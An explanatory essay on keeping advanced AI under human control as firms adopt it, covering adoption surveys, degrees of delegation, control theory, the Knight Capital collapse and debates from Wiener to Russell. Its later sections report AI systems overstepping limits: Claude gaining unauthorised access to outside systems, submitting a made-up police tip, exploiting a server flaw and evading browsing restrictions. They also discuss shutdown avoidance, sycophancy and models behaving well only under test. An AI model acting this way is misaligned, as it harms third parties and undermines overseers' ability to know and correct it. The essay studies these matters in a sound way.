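# Controlling advanced AI as computerisation spreads through industrial economies

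## Computerisation and the learned models it now spreads

Computerisation is the transfer of tasks and decisions from people to computer systems. It began in the industrial economies in the 1950s with payrolls and ledgers, and for most of its history programmers found out what a clerk did and wrote the steps down as instructions for a machine. Much of what firms now adopt as artificial intelligence (AI) instead gets its behaviour from data, and even the companies that build the most capable systems do not fully understand how those systems produce their outputs. Controlling such systems means knowing what they are doing and being able to correct or stop them in time. Whether people can do this depends partly on how the systems work and partly on how much authority people give them.

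Computerisation shifts decisions from people to computers, which distinguishes it from digitisation and mechanisation. Digitisation converts information into a form that computers can store and process. A bank that scans its paper loan files has digitised them, but its loan officers still make decisions as before. Mechanisation replaces human or animal muscle with machinery. A power loom does the weaving, but a weaver still watches the cloth and decides when to stop. A single machine can combine computerisation and mechanisation, as in the industrial control equipment that opens and closes valves in a chemical plant.

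Economists have used the word more narrowly. Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) defined computerisation as the automation of jobs by computer-controlled equipment, and cited research that found declining employment in routine jobs, which consist mostly of tasks with well-defined procedures. Computerisation was limited to routine work because programmers can write down only the steps that somebody can state, and people do many things, such as recognising a face or judging whether a letter sounds honest, without being able to state the steps. The wider sense, which covers decisions as well as jobs, is more useful here because a computer can take over a decision without eliminating the job it was part of. In a US Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*,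 2026).

### Written programs and learned models

Suppose a bank wants to computerise its decisions on small loans. It could use a written program that refuses applicants if the repayments would take more than 35% of their income or if they have missed a payment in the past year, and approves everyone else. Anyone who can read the code can predict the decision on any application. The bank can tell refused applicants the true reason, and a programmer can delete the second rule without changing the first. Real banking software runs to millions of lines, no single person has read all of it, and it contains plenty of mistakes. Still, each line states a step that an engineer can read, and with enough patience she can trace any output back to the lines that produced it.

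A learned model has numbers where the written program has rules, and the numbers come from past cases. Say the bank holds records of 100,000 old loans, each with some facts about the borrower and a note of whether the borrower defaulted. The simplest useful model turns the facts about a new applicant, x₁ to xₙ, into a score z and the score into a probability of default p:

z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

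p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The numbers b and w₁ to wₙ are the model's parameters. Training sets their values, without anyone choosing them, by repeating one small correction. For each old loan, the training program computes p, compares it with the outcome (y = 1 for a default, y = 0 for a loan repaid), and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that shrinks the error. For this model, it adds η(y − p)xᵢ to each wᵢ and η(y − p) to b, where η is a small step size that the engineer picks.

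A model with a single input, the number of missed payments, starts with both parameters at zero and so gives every applicant a default probability of 0.50. The first record is of a borrower who missed two payments and then defaulted. With η at 0.1, the parameter w rises from 0 to 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.1, b rises to 0.05, and the estimate for that borrower rises to 0.56. After many passes through the records, the parameters settle at values that fit them, without anyone at the bank deciding how much missed payments should count.

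A person can still interpret a model with a dozen parameters, since a large positive w on missed payments is close to a rule. The models behind recent AI are neural networks, which stack many such calculations in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. Training works on the same principle, and the chain rule of calculus gives the direction in which to move each parameter. But a parameter deep inside the network multiplies a quantity that has no name and is itself a blend of thousands of others, and any one piece of behaviour depends on a great many parameters at once. The company can look up every parameter and still not know why the network refused a given applicant, which is one form of opacity.

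A large language model is a neural network, often with hundreds of billions of parameters, that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. The first stage of training uses an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters solely to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Later stages adjust the same parameters further. Some train the model to imitate example answers, while others use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

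Engineers design the network, write the training code and often the scoring procedure, and choose the data, but they do not write the model's behaviour. A general-purpose language model can produce a plausible verdict on a loan application even though none of its files contains a rule about loans. The bank can add instructions in plain English, for instance that the system must never approve a loan without proof of income. The model processes such an instruction as more input text rather than executing it as program code, so the output will usually conform to it but is not guaranteed to.

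An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Developers usually build one by writing a program that calls a language model. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, which for the bank might include a credit-record query, the customer database and an email account. When the model's output names a tool in an agreed format, the program runs that tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the output marks the task as finished. People choose the tools but don't set the order of the steps in advance. An agent without access to the payments system has no ordinary way to pay anyone, so what an agent can do depends on the permissions people grant it as well as on the model's ability.

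### Three degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving a system authority over a decision. Three degrees of delegation are enough for most purposes. If an applicant wants £12,000 to buy a van, for example, the system can advise a person, act after a person approves, or act alone.

When the system advises, it shows a loan officer an estimate, such as a 7% chance of default, perhaps with a recommendation to lend. The officer reads the application, calls the applicant if she likes, and decides. She can ignore the estimate. A model error does harm only if she fails to catch it.

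Where the system needs approval to act, it gathers the records, reaches a verdict, drafts the letter and prepares the payment before the officer clicks to approve. She used to make the decision herself, but now she only approves or vetoes the system's, and she sees the case as the system presents it.

When the system acts alone, the applicant gets the money or a refusal within seconds, and no employee knows of it at the time. Bank staff may review a sample of cases each month or study the default rate a year later. They can then change the system for future applicants, but the decision about the man with the van has already taken effect.

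The same model, with the same parameters, can be used in all three arrangements. They differ in the program around the model and in the bank's procedures, so nobody can infer how much a firm delegates from the kind of model it has bought. A bank can also mix the arrangements, for instance by letting software approve loans under £5,000 on its own while an officer handles larger loans and all refusals. The formal arrangement can also overstate the human's role. An officer who approves two hundred cases an hour has not read them, and her bank is in practice letting the system act alone.

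### How far AI has spread

Several large surveys measure how many firms use AI. In the United States, the Census Bureau runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) uses this survey, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, uses a longer supplement to it. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, surveys firms across the member states, and data.europa.eu, the Union's open-data portal, presents the results in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. Finland's statistics office, Tilastokeskus, has published newer national figures in *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026). In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade reports the government's telephone survey in *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026),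 and Saxton's *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (2026) summarises the main results. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a separate business survey. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to ask senior executives in four countries the same questions.

| Source | Period | Firms covered | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
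| U.S. Census Bureau | Dec 2025 to May 2026 | US employers of all sizes | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | US employers of all sizes | AI in a business function | 18%; 32% weighted by employment |
| data.europa.eu | 2025 | EU firms with 10 or more staff | At least one AI technology | 20.0% |
| Tilastokeskus | Spring 2026 | Finnish firms with 10 or more staff | Systems that use data to produce, for example, predictions, recommendations or decisions | 55% |
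| Saxton, on the UK government survey | Jan to Apr 2026 | 3,503 UK firms with 5 or more staff | Business use of AI | 32% |
| ONS | June 2026 | UK firms with 10 or more staff | At least one AI technology | 35% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Current use of AI technologies, as executives report it | 69% |

The share has risen wherever statisticians have repeated a question. In the European Union it rose only from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, then reached 20.0% two years later. The British government survey found 16% in 2025 and twice that a year later, and the ONS series has risen from about 12% to about 35% since September 2023. In Finland the share rose by 17 percentage points in a single year. The American series began at 3.7% in September 2023, as Tabarrok recounts, and reached about 10% by late 2025. The question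 then changed, so later figures form a separate series. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that series rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, which means the 17 to 20% in the table is already out of date.

AI has spread unevenly across countries and industries. In 2025, the share of businesses using AI within the EU ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. In Britain, the ONS found that 58% of information and communication businesses used AI, compared with 13% of construction businesses. In Finland, 96% of firms in publishing, telecommunications and IT services use AI, as do 83% of all firms with at least 100 staff.

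### Why the figures differ

The survey figures of 18% and 69%, both from the same winter, do not contradict each other because they measure different things. The American data show roughly how much each difference contributes to the gap.

Measured AI use can depend heavily on how a survey words the question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and measured use jumped to about 18%. A furniture maker whose bookkeeper drafts emails with a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing between the old series and the new, against 47% in professional services. This is consistent with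 manufacturers having used AI in the office but left it out of their earlier answers. The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order introduced the term "Super Intelligence". It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that it was formerly AI, as Willison (2026) documents in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. This time the figures hardly moved, at 24.2% and then 25.0% in the first two surveys with the new term.

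Estimates of AI use also differ because they weight firms differently. Allen reports that about 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees but together account for only 27% of employment, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employees account for 56%. Large firms are more likely to use AI. In Willison's chart of the Census data up to October 2026, the rate is 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% for the size groups below 50. Combining these figures with Allen's gives a rate of about 23% if each firm counts once and about 34% if firms are weighted by staff. The second figure estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves.

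Weighting explains only part of the gap, however. In the American survey used in the study by Yotzov and colleagues, executives reported AI use in firms with 78% of employment in November 2025. The Census supplement, weighted the same way and covering nearly the same months, found 32%. Allen compared the executives' 78% with the Census Bureau's unweighted 18% and judged that samples and units of analysis were probably the biggest cause of the difference. The supplement's 32% suggests that they explain less than Allen thought, and that the question and the person answering it explain more. Executives may know of uses that the person filling in a Census form does not, and about 10 to 11% of Census respondents say they do not know. Executives may also feel some pressure to report that their firm is keeping up, a possibility that Allen raises but does not resolve.

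British figures vary for similar reasons. The official figures are 32% and 35%, while British executives report 71%, a figure the ONS itself cites. Etheridge and Morais, in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, found that over half of nearly 700 smaller firms surveyed by the British Chambers of Commerce in early 2026 used AI, though only around one in ten had a system tailored to its own operations. Employees report more use than employers do, with 55% telling the ONS that they use AI for work or education. Some workers use AI on their own initiative, without the knowledge of the person who answers surveys for the firm.

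### How much authority the systems hold

None of these percentages measures delegation. A firm is counted once, whether a clerk uses a chatbot to tidy up a letter or an agent issues refunds overnight without supervision. The Finnish definition covers predictions, recommendations and decisions alike. Fox's *More than 20% of businesses in Ireland used AI in 2025* reports that Irish official statistics put "automating workflows or assisting in decision making" into a single category, which 29% of large enterprises fall under. A study of delegation would need to separate the two. The adoption rate could double while people kept every decision, or stay the same while much authority moved to AI, since a bank already counted as a user adds nothing to the total when it stops having officers approve its loans.

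Data on the depth of use come closer, and most of them point to shallow use. Among British firms with AI, only 10% told the ONS that they use it extensively, and the average number of AI technologies per firm has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of an hour and a half. In the American supplement, 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to augment tasks that people still do. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number, according to slides from the U.S. Census Bureau.

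Software that augments a task can still have considerable authority over the result, though. A loan officer whose software ranks the day's applications keeps her task, but the ranking may settle who gets a loan if she runs out of time halfway down the list. The British government survey has some information on whether people check AI outputs. Saxton reports that 81% of businesses using AI check what it produces, down from 84% in 2025, and that 8% of medium-sized firms do no checking. The three-point fall could be chance. If about a third of the 3,503 interviews were with users, the 81% is based on some 1,100 firms and the earlier figure probably on fewer.

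Finance has the best data on how much firms delegate to AI agents. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, published a survey of 196 firms, 105 of which answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents. The same share used them for decision support, which corresponds to a system that advises. About 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions. Some 46% used agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

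DIGIT took the 2% as a sign of how little independence financial firms allow. The 46% deserves as much attention, because an agent that executes actions within set rules seems to act alone inside a boundary, much like the software that approves every loan under £5,000. How much authority it has depends on where the boundary lies and how many cases fall inside it, and a survey that counts firms cannot show either. These firms do mostly keep agents away from the most important decisions. No more than 9% expected to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. The regulators also cautioned that their results describe only the firms that took part.

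A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, gives a far higher figure. It reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. There is no agreed scale of delegation, so the 2% and 93% figures can both be accurate if the second counts as autonomy any action that an agent takes without a person's sign-off, however minor or tightly bounded.

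The FCA expects delegation to rise. In *The Mills Review*, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance up to 2030 and beyond, Sheldon Mills describes the central change as a move from financial activity that people lead, one episode at a time, to continuous, delegated services, with AI used inside firms, in consumer interfaces and within regulators.

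## What it means to control a system

A bank can delegate a decision and still control it. If software approves every loan under £5,000, the bank's managers remain in control as long as they know what the software is approving, can foresee how it will treat next month's applicants, can correct or stop it before bad loans pile up, and can manage without it while they repair it. Control of a system consists of these four abilities. People can have them to different degrees, so the managers may control the lending software while the bank's customers, and even the loan officers who work alongside it, do not.

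### Four conditions of control

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, once lost nearly $7.5 million because nobody there knew what one of its systems was doing. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, recounts how the firm used test data one weekend in October 2011 to rehearse recovering from a disaster. One trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and its software generated price quotes from them. The desk could presumably have switched the software off at any moment, but the firm had no way to test whether a system was relying on stale data.

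In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to reveal that a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, was excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. OpenAI was able to withdraw the version once it understood the problem, and did so within days, but users had already had a great many conversations with it.

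Intervention can also come too late. On 1 August 2012 Knight lost over $460 million through its order router, a program that split customers' share orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch for another purpose, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

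When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server set off Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were complete. The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, leaving Knight with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold.

Knight's staff had warnings and a way to stop the trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed such messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw a large volume of positions building up as soon as trading began. Technicians then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those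 as well. The SEC found that Knight had given the technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

An intervention succeeds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm

The account that collected Knight's unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions grew evenly, they passed that limit in under a second. A person watching a screen could not have enforced it, but software could have, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. Engineers could read the router's code because it was an ordinary written program. They could not find the fault in 45 minutes, but they did not need to find it to stop the router, because stopping a system takes much less knowledge than repairing it.

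The remaining condition is that people can bear the consequences of stopping the system. Knight would have lost some business by disconnecting the router, but surely far less than $460 million. Stopping other systems can do more harm than leaving them running. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observe that owners can safely shut down nearly all present-day machines, but that the internet has no owner and is hard to shut down by legitimate means. Network operators can turn off their own equipment, but payments, hospital records and telephone calls depend on the network, so a general shutdown would do more damage than most of the faults it might fix. A single firm can end up in a similar position. If the bank dismisses its loan officers after the software takes over, it can still switch the software off in a second, but it will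 then be unable to lend.

### Controllability and observability

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, defines two of these abilities exactly. Its central concept is a system's state, the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will behave. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the properties of controllability and observability. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if someone who knows the inputs and watches the outputs for a finite time can work out the state.

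Two water tanks, one above the other, are enough to illustrate both. Every minute, half the water in the upper tank runs into the lower one, and half the water in the lower tank drains away. Let x₁ and x₂ be the litres in the upper and lower tanks, and let an operator pump u litres into the upper tank during the minute, or out of it if u is negative. A minute later the levels are

x₁′ = ½x₁ + u

x₂′ = ½x₁ + ½x₂

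As far as the equations go, she can bring the tanks to any pair of levels within two minutes. Starting with both empty, she gets 20 litres in the upper tank and 30 in the lower by pumping in 60 litres in the first minute and taking out 10 in the second. If the pump fed the lower tank instead, the system would be uncontrollable, because she could not change the level in the upper tank.

Now suppose that the pump is off and only one tank has a gauge. If the gauge is on the lower tank, it might read 40 litres and, a minute later, 50. Half of the 40 litres stayed, so the other 30 came from above, and the upper tank must have held 60. The operator can therefore work out both levels from one gauge. A gauge on the upper tank would read 60 and then 30 whatever the lower tank held, so the lower level would be unobservable. With the pump and the gauge both on the upper tank, the system is controllable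 but not observable, and the operator could flood the floor without knowing it.

Both properties concern what is possible in principle. The equations include no limit on the size of the pump and no cost for running it, and a system can be controllable in Kalman's sense even if the right input would take a month to find. To make use of either property, the engineer also needs the right equations and must know what each number stands for. A neural network's developer can observe its entire state, but that alone isn't enough to usefully forecast what the network will do.

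### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was more concerned with what people can do in the time available. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that even if people can eventually understand any machine they build, they may take longer to do so than the machine takes to finish its task. Their criticism would then come too late to matter, just as a driver may hit a wall before he can react to seeing it.

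Wiener saw that the power to act is useless without timely information. He compared the human supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his body. Paralysis corresponds roughly to a loss of controllability, and ataxia to a loss of observability. Wiener considered ataxia as disabling as paralysis.

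He also argued that speed makes mistakes about purpose more dangerous. When people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain that they have given it the aim they actually hold and not "a colorful imitation of it". The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) treats the difficulty of stating the right aim as the essence of Wiener's position, arguing that ordinary language is too weak to specify how an automaton should behave. But an imprecise instruction does little harm if somebody can correct it quickly, and the 1960 paper gives at least as much weight to time.

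Wiener's main example of a machine surpassing its maker was a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will and does not work by magic, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

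Samuel was right that a machine's behaviour comes from what people put into it, and Wiener's argument does not require a machine to have a will. But people do not always know what they have put in. Samuel wrote the procedure by which his program learned from its games, and the procedure found settings he had not known, which let the program beat him. Engineers who train a modern learned model also write the procedure without knowing what settings it will find. Even a program written by hand can surprise the firm that runs it, as Knight's router did on 1 August, though everything it did came from code that Knight had put there.

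Wiener also went too far when he concluded that learning machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers because they play in ways the makers cannot foresee. A draughts program's moves can't be foreseen, but anyone can watch each move and switch the program off without doing any harm. Only one of the four conditions fails, and in this case the failure is harmless. As Wiener said himself, his argument about time applies where a machine's actions are fast and hard to reverse. It also assumes that a human must make the correction, but an automatic limit can work at the machine's own speed if someone has foreseen which limit to set.

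Twenty years later, Samuel (1981) thought events had settled the matter. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called Wiener's later worries an almost paranoid obsession and his fears largely unjustified. Computers' good record up to 1981 is weak evidence for this view, because few computers then had the authority to act alone on anything important. Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain far less complex than the brain and did not foresee how quickly they would improve.

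### Two meanings of "the control problem"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), call the task of controlling a system more capable than its makers "the control problem". Bostrom divides possible solutions into those that limit what the system can do and those that shape its goals. Russell starts from Wiener's remark about purpose. A machine built to achieve a fixed objective will do less towards it once it is switched off, so if it plans well enough, its plans will tend to include staying on, even if it has no instinct for survival. This changes the condition about intervention, because such a machine may try to prevent people from disconnecting it, which Knight's router did not do.

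Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, and a simple example shows why this might work. Suppose a machine assigns a 60% chance to an action being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the owner knows which case it is and will switch the machine off in the bad one, letting her decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. So a machine that maximises expected value to its owner leaves the decision to her. If the machine is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by deferring to her.

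The result also depends on the owner's judgement. If she decides wrongly in 40% of cases of either kind, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting at once. If the machine estimated that she would make even more mistakes, acting without her would, by its estimate, be worth more than waiting.

Psychologists who study people working with machines use "the control problem" differently, to mean that a person supervising a reliable system becomes complacent, stops checking it, and misses the rare error. Unless the system is nearly perfect, supervision tends to get worse as the system gets better. The problem doesn't require a machine that is smarter than its makers or has an objective, and a loan officer who clicks through two hundred cases an hour already has it.

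### Meaningful human control

Having a person present is therefore not enough. Diplomats and lawyers who debated autonomous weapons used the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what more they wanted. The phrase became popular before anyone had defined it well, and according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, it remains vague and contested in law.

The best-known philosophical definition comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since that person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

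A system satisfies the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons, and would respond differently if those reasons or the facts were different. A system can give the right answers without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that successfully distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A lending model could approve all the right people this year because of a similar coincidence, and start refusing them when the coincidence ends.

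The tracing condition says that it should be possible to trace what an automated system does back to at least one responsible person. Similarly, a drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but he is still to blame because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to clinical software, quotes the condition as requiring "a proper moral understanding" in someone who designs the system or interacts with it. This person need not be the one operating it. At Knight, responsibility can be traced beyond the technician who missed a server to whoever decided that nobody needed to check his work.

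The tracking condition differs greatly from Kalman's idea of control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that classic control theory deals with the causal link between a controller and a system, while meaningful human control depends more on whether the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. A system could meet this condition with nobody watching it. The reasons may belong to designers or legislators instead of the operator, and they may be bad ones, so a system under meaningful human control can still do wrong.

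The definition's breadth makes it useful for decisions that are too fast or too numerous for people to approve individually. But as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge, people who disagree about which moral reasons are relevant will disagree about whether a system tracks them. A system that responds to human reasons ought to respond to a good reason for stopping, but the definition does not limit how long stopping may take or how much expense or harm it may cause.

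### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI as delegation, which they say requires three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey what it should do. Control is the ability to retain or regain command of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed.

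Critch and Krueger treat a plug as a special case because pulling it overrides instructions from every other channel. Without that distinction, the line between instruction and control could look arbitrary, since pulling the plug is also, in a sense, an instruction to stop. The bank's plain-English rule about proof of income is an instruction to its lending agent, and the model may fail to follow it. Cutting off the agent's access to the payments system is control, because it works whatever the model outputs.

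This sense of control is narrower than the four conditions because it covers intervention but not knowledge or foresight, which fall under comprehension. Its advantage is that it leaves open whether people can control a system they do not understand, a question that a broad definition risks settling in advance. Its drawback is that a firm could claim to control a system merely because it can be unplugged, even if nobody there would know when to unplug it.

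Control also depends on how many people and systems are involved, because controlling each piece of software in an economy does not guarantee control over their combined effects. Critch and Krueger distinguish one person delegating to one system from cases with several people or systems, and cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as competing firms' trading algorithms interacted. Each firm could switch off its own program, but no single firm could stop the crash by doing so.

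### Loss of control

AI researchers distinguish loss of control from a lapse of control. Casper and Mindermann, writing for more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, define loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Knight's accident does not meet this definition because the firm stopped its router, although the 45-minute delay was ruinous.

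The definition covers systems that actively undermine human control to pursue their own goals, which is Bostrom and Russell's concern, as well as control that people cede passively. Casper and Mindermann describe two other ways of losing control that don't require a machine to rebel. People may deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and some agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. AI systems may also gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people no longer direct their own institutions. According to the document, as of July 2026 AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, though there was growing evidence of capabilities that would contribute to one.

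Passive loss of control is hard to recognise because most of the conditions of control may still hold. A government could know what its systems were doing, foresee what they would do next and have a working off-switch, yet be unable to run its tax office or its hospitals without them. Whether it still has a "clear path" back depends on how much hardship that path may involve, which the definition leaves unspecified. The four conditions at least identify the problem, which is the disruption that stopping the systems would cause. That disruption can grow for years without any single decision to give up control.

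Arguments about AI draw on different accounts of control, and a conclusion reached under one may not hold under another. The argument that wider use of AI weakens control relies mostly on complacent supervisors, Wiener's point about speed, and the passive route to loss of control. The dispute over whether control requires transparency depends on how much comprehension, in Critch and Krueger's sense, people need to intervene well. Verification helps with foresight, but Wiener's problem of purpose arises whenever the specification fails to capture what people want. Aviation and other safety-critical industries combine the engineer's idea of control with a demand for traceable responsibility. Bostrom and Russell's account is most relevant to the value of tests, because a sufficiently capable system might behave well only during tests.

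## Why wider use of AI puts control in question

A bank can keep one lending program under control if enough people watch it closely. According to the argument about wider use, firms run short of people and attention as they delegate more. Software makes more decisions than anyone can check, and the people who do check it become worse at catching its errors. Firms dismiss the staff who could do the work without the software, so it becomes expensive to stop using it. Many firms rent the same few models, so an error at one firm is likely to occur at others at the same time. A firm that limits its use of AI for any of these reasons may lose business to one that does not.

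This argument applies even if AI systems have no aims of their own. Its premises can also be true separately, since dependence on a system could make it too costly to stop even if its reviewers caught every error.

### Decisions outnumber reviewers

Suppose a payments company uses software to accept or block a million card payments a day, and the software gets one in 10,000 wrong, or 100 a day. The company has people review 1% of the decisions, or 10,000. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each case gets through 160 in a working day, so the company needs 63 reviewers. If they pick cases at random and catch every error in the cases they check, they will find, on average, one of the day's 100 errors. On 37% of days (0.99 to the power of 100) they will find none. Checking every decision would take 6,250 reviewers.

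Random review can keep the average error rate under control at a modest cost. Factories test a few items from each batch to learn whether the process is sound, rather than to catch individual errors, and the payments company can do the same. If the error rate rose tenfold overnight, its reviewers would find about ten errors the next day instead of one, and managers would know that something had changed. But random review does little about rare disasters. If one decision in 10 million is catastrophic, the software makes such a decision about every ten days, and the reviewers see one about every 1,000 days.

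The company could also direct its reviewers to suspicious payments. If a second program flags the 1% of payments that look most suspicious, and these include 60 of the day's errors, the same 63 people can find up to 60 errors instead of one. The second program will have missed the other 40, and people will hear of them only from customers.

Another answer is to have AI review AI, so that the number of human reviewers no longer limits how much can be checked. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has done this. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search for affected runs, scanned about 141,000 transcripts, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised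 access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, which one person reading 160 a day would have needed about 250 years to review. Claude reviewed them and did not find anything else as serious.

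AI can therefore review far more material than people can. But the fourth incident went undetected because nobody had sent the reviewer to the right transcripts, and faster reading does not solve that problem. An AI reviewer may also miss errors made by other models, depending on how much their blind spots overlap.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

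The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed the case two days later, along with other unintended actions by Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour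 to what it calls persistence, working around an obstacle to a task when Claude should stop.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all this as minimal, and nothing in the published accounts contradicts that. The police tip is still a clear case of people not knowing what their system had done. By the time anyone at the company knew about it, only the spam marking had kept it from reaching a detective. Anthropic also failed to foresee the tip. It had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out filling in forms. Anthropic employs many people to study how Claude behaves, which few firms that rent its models do.

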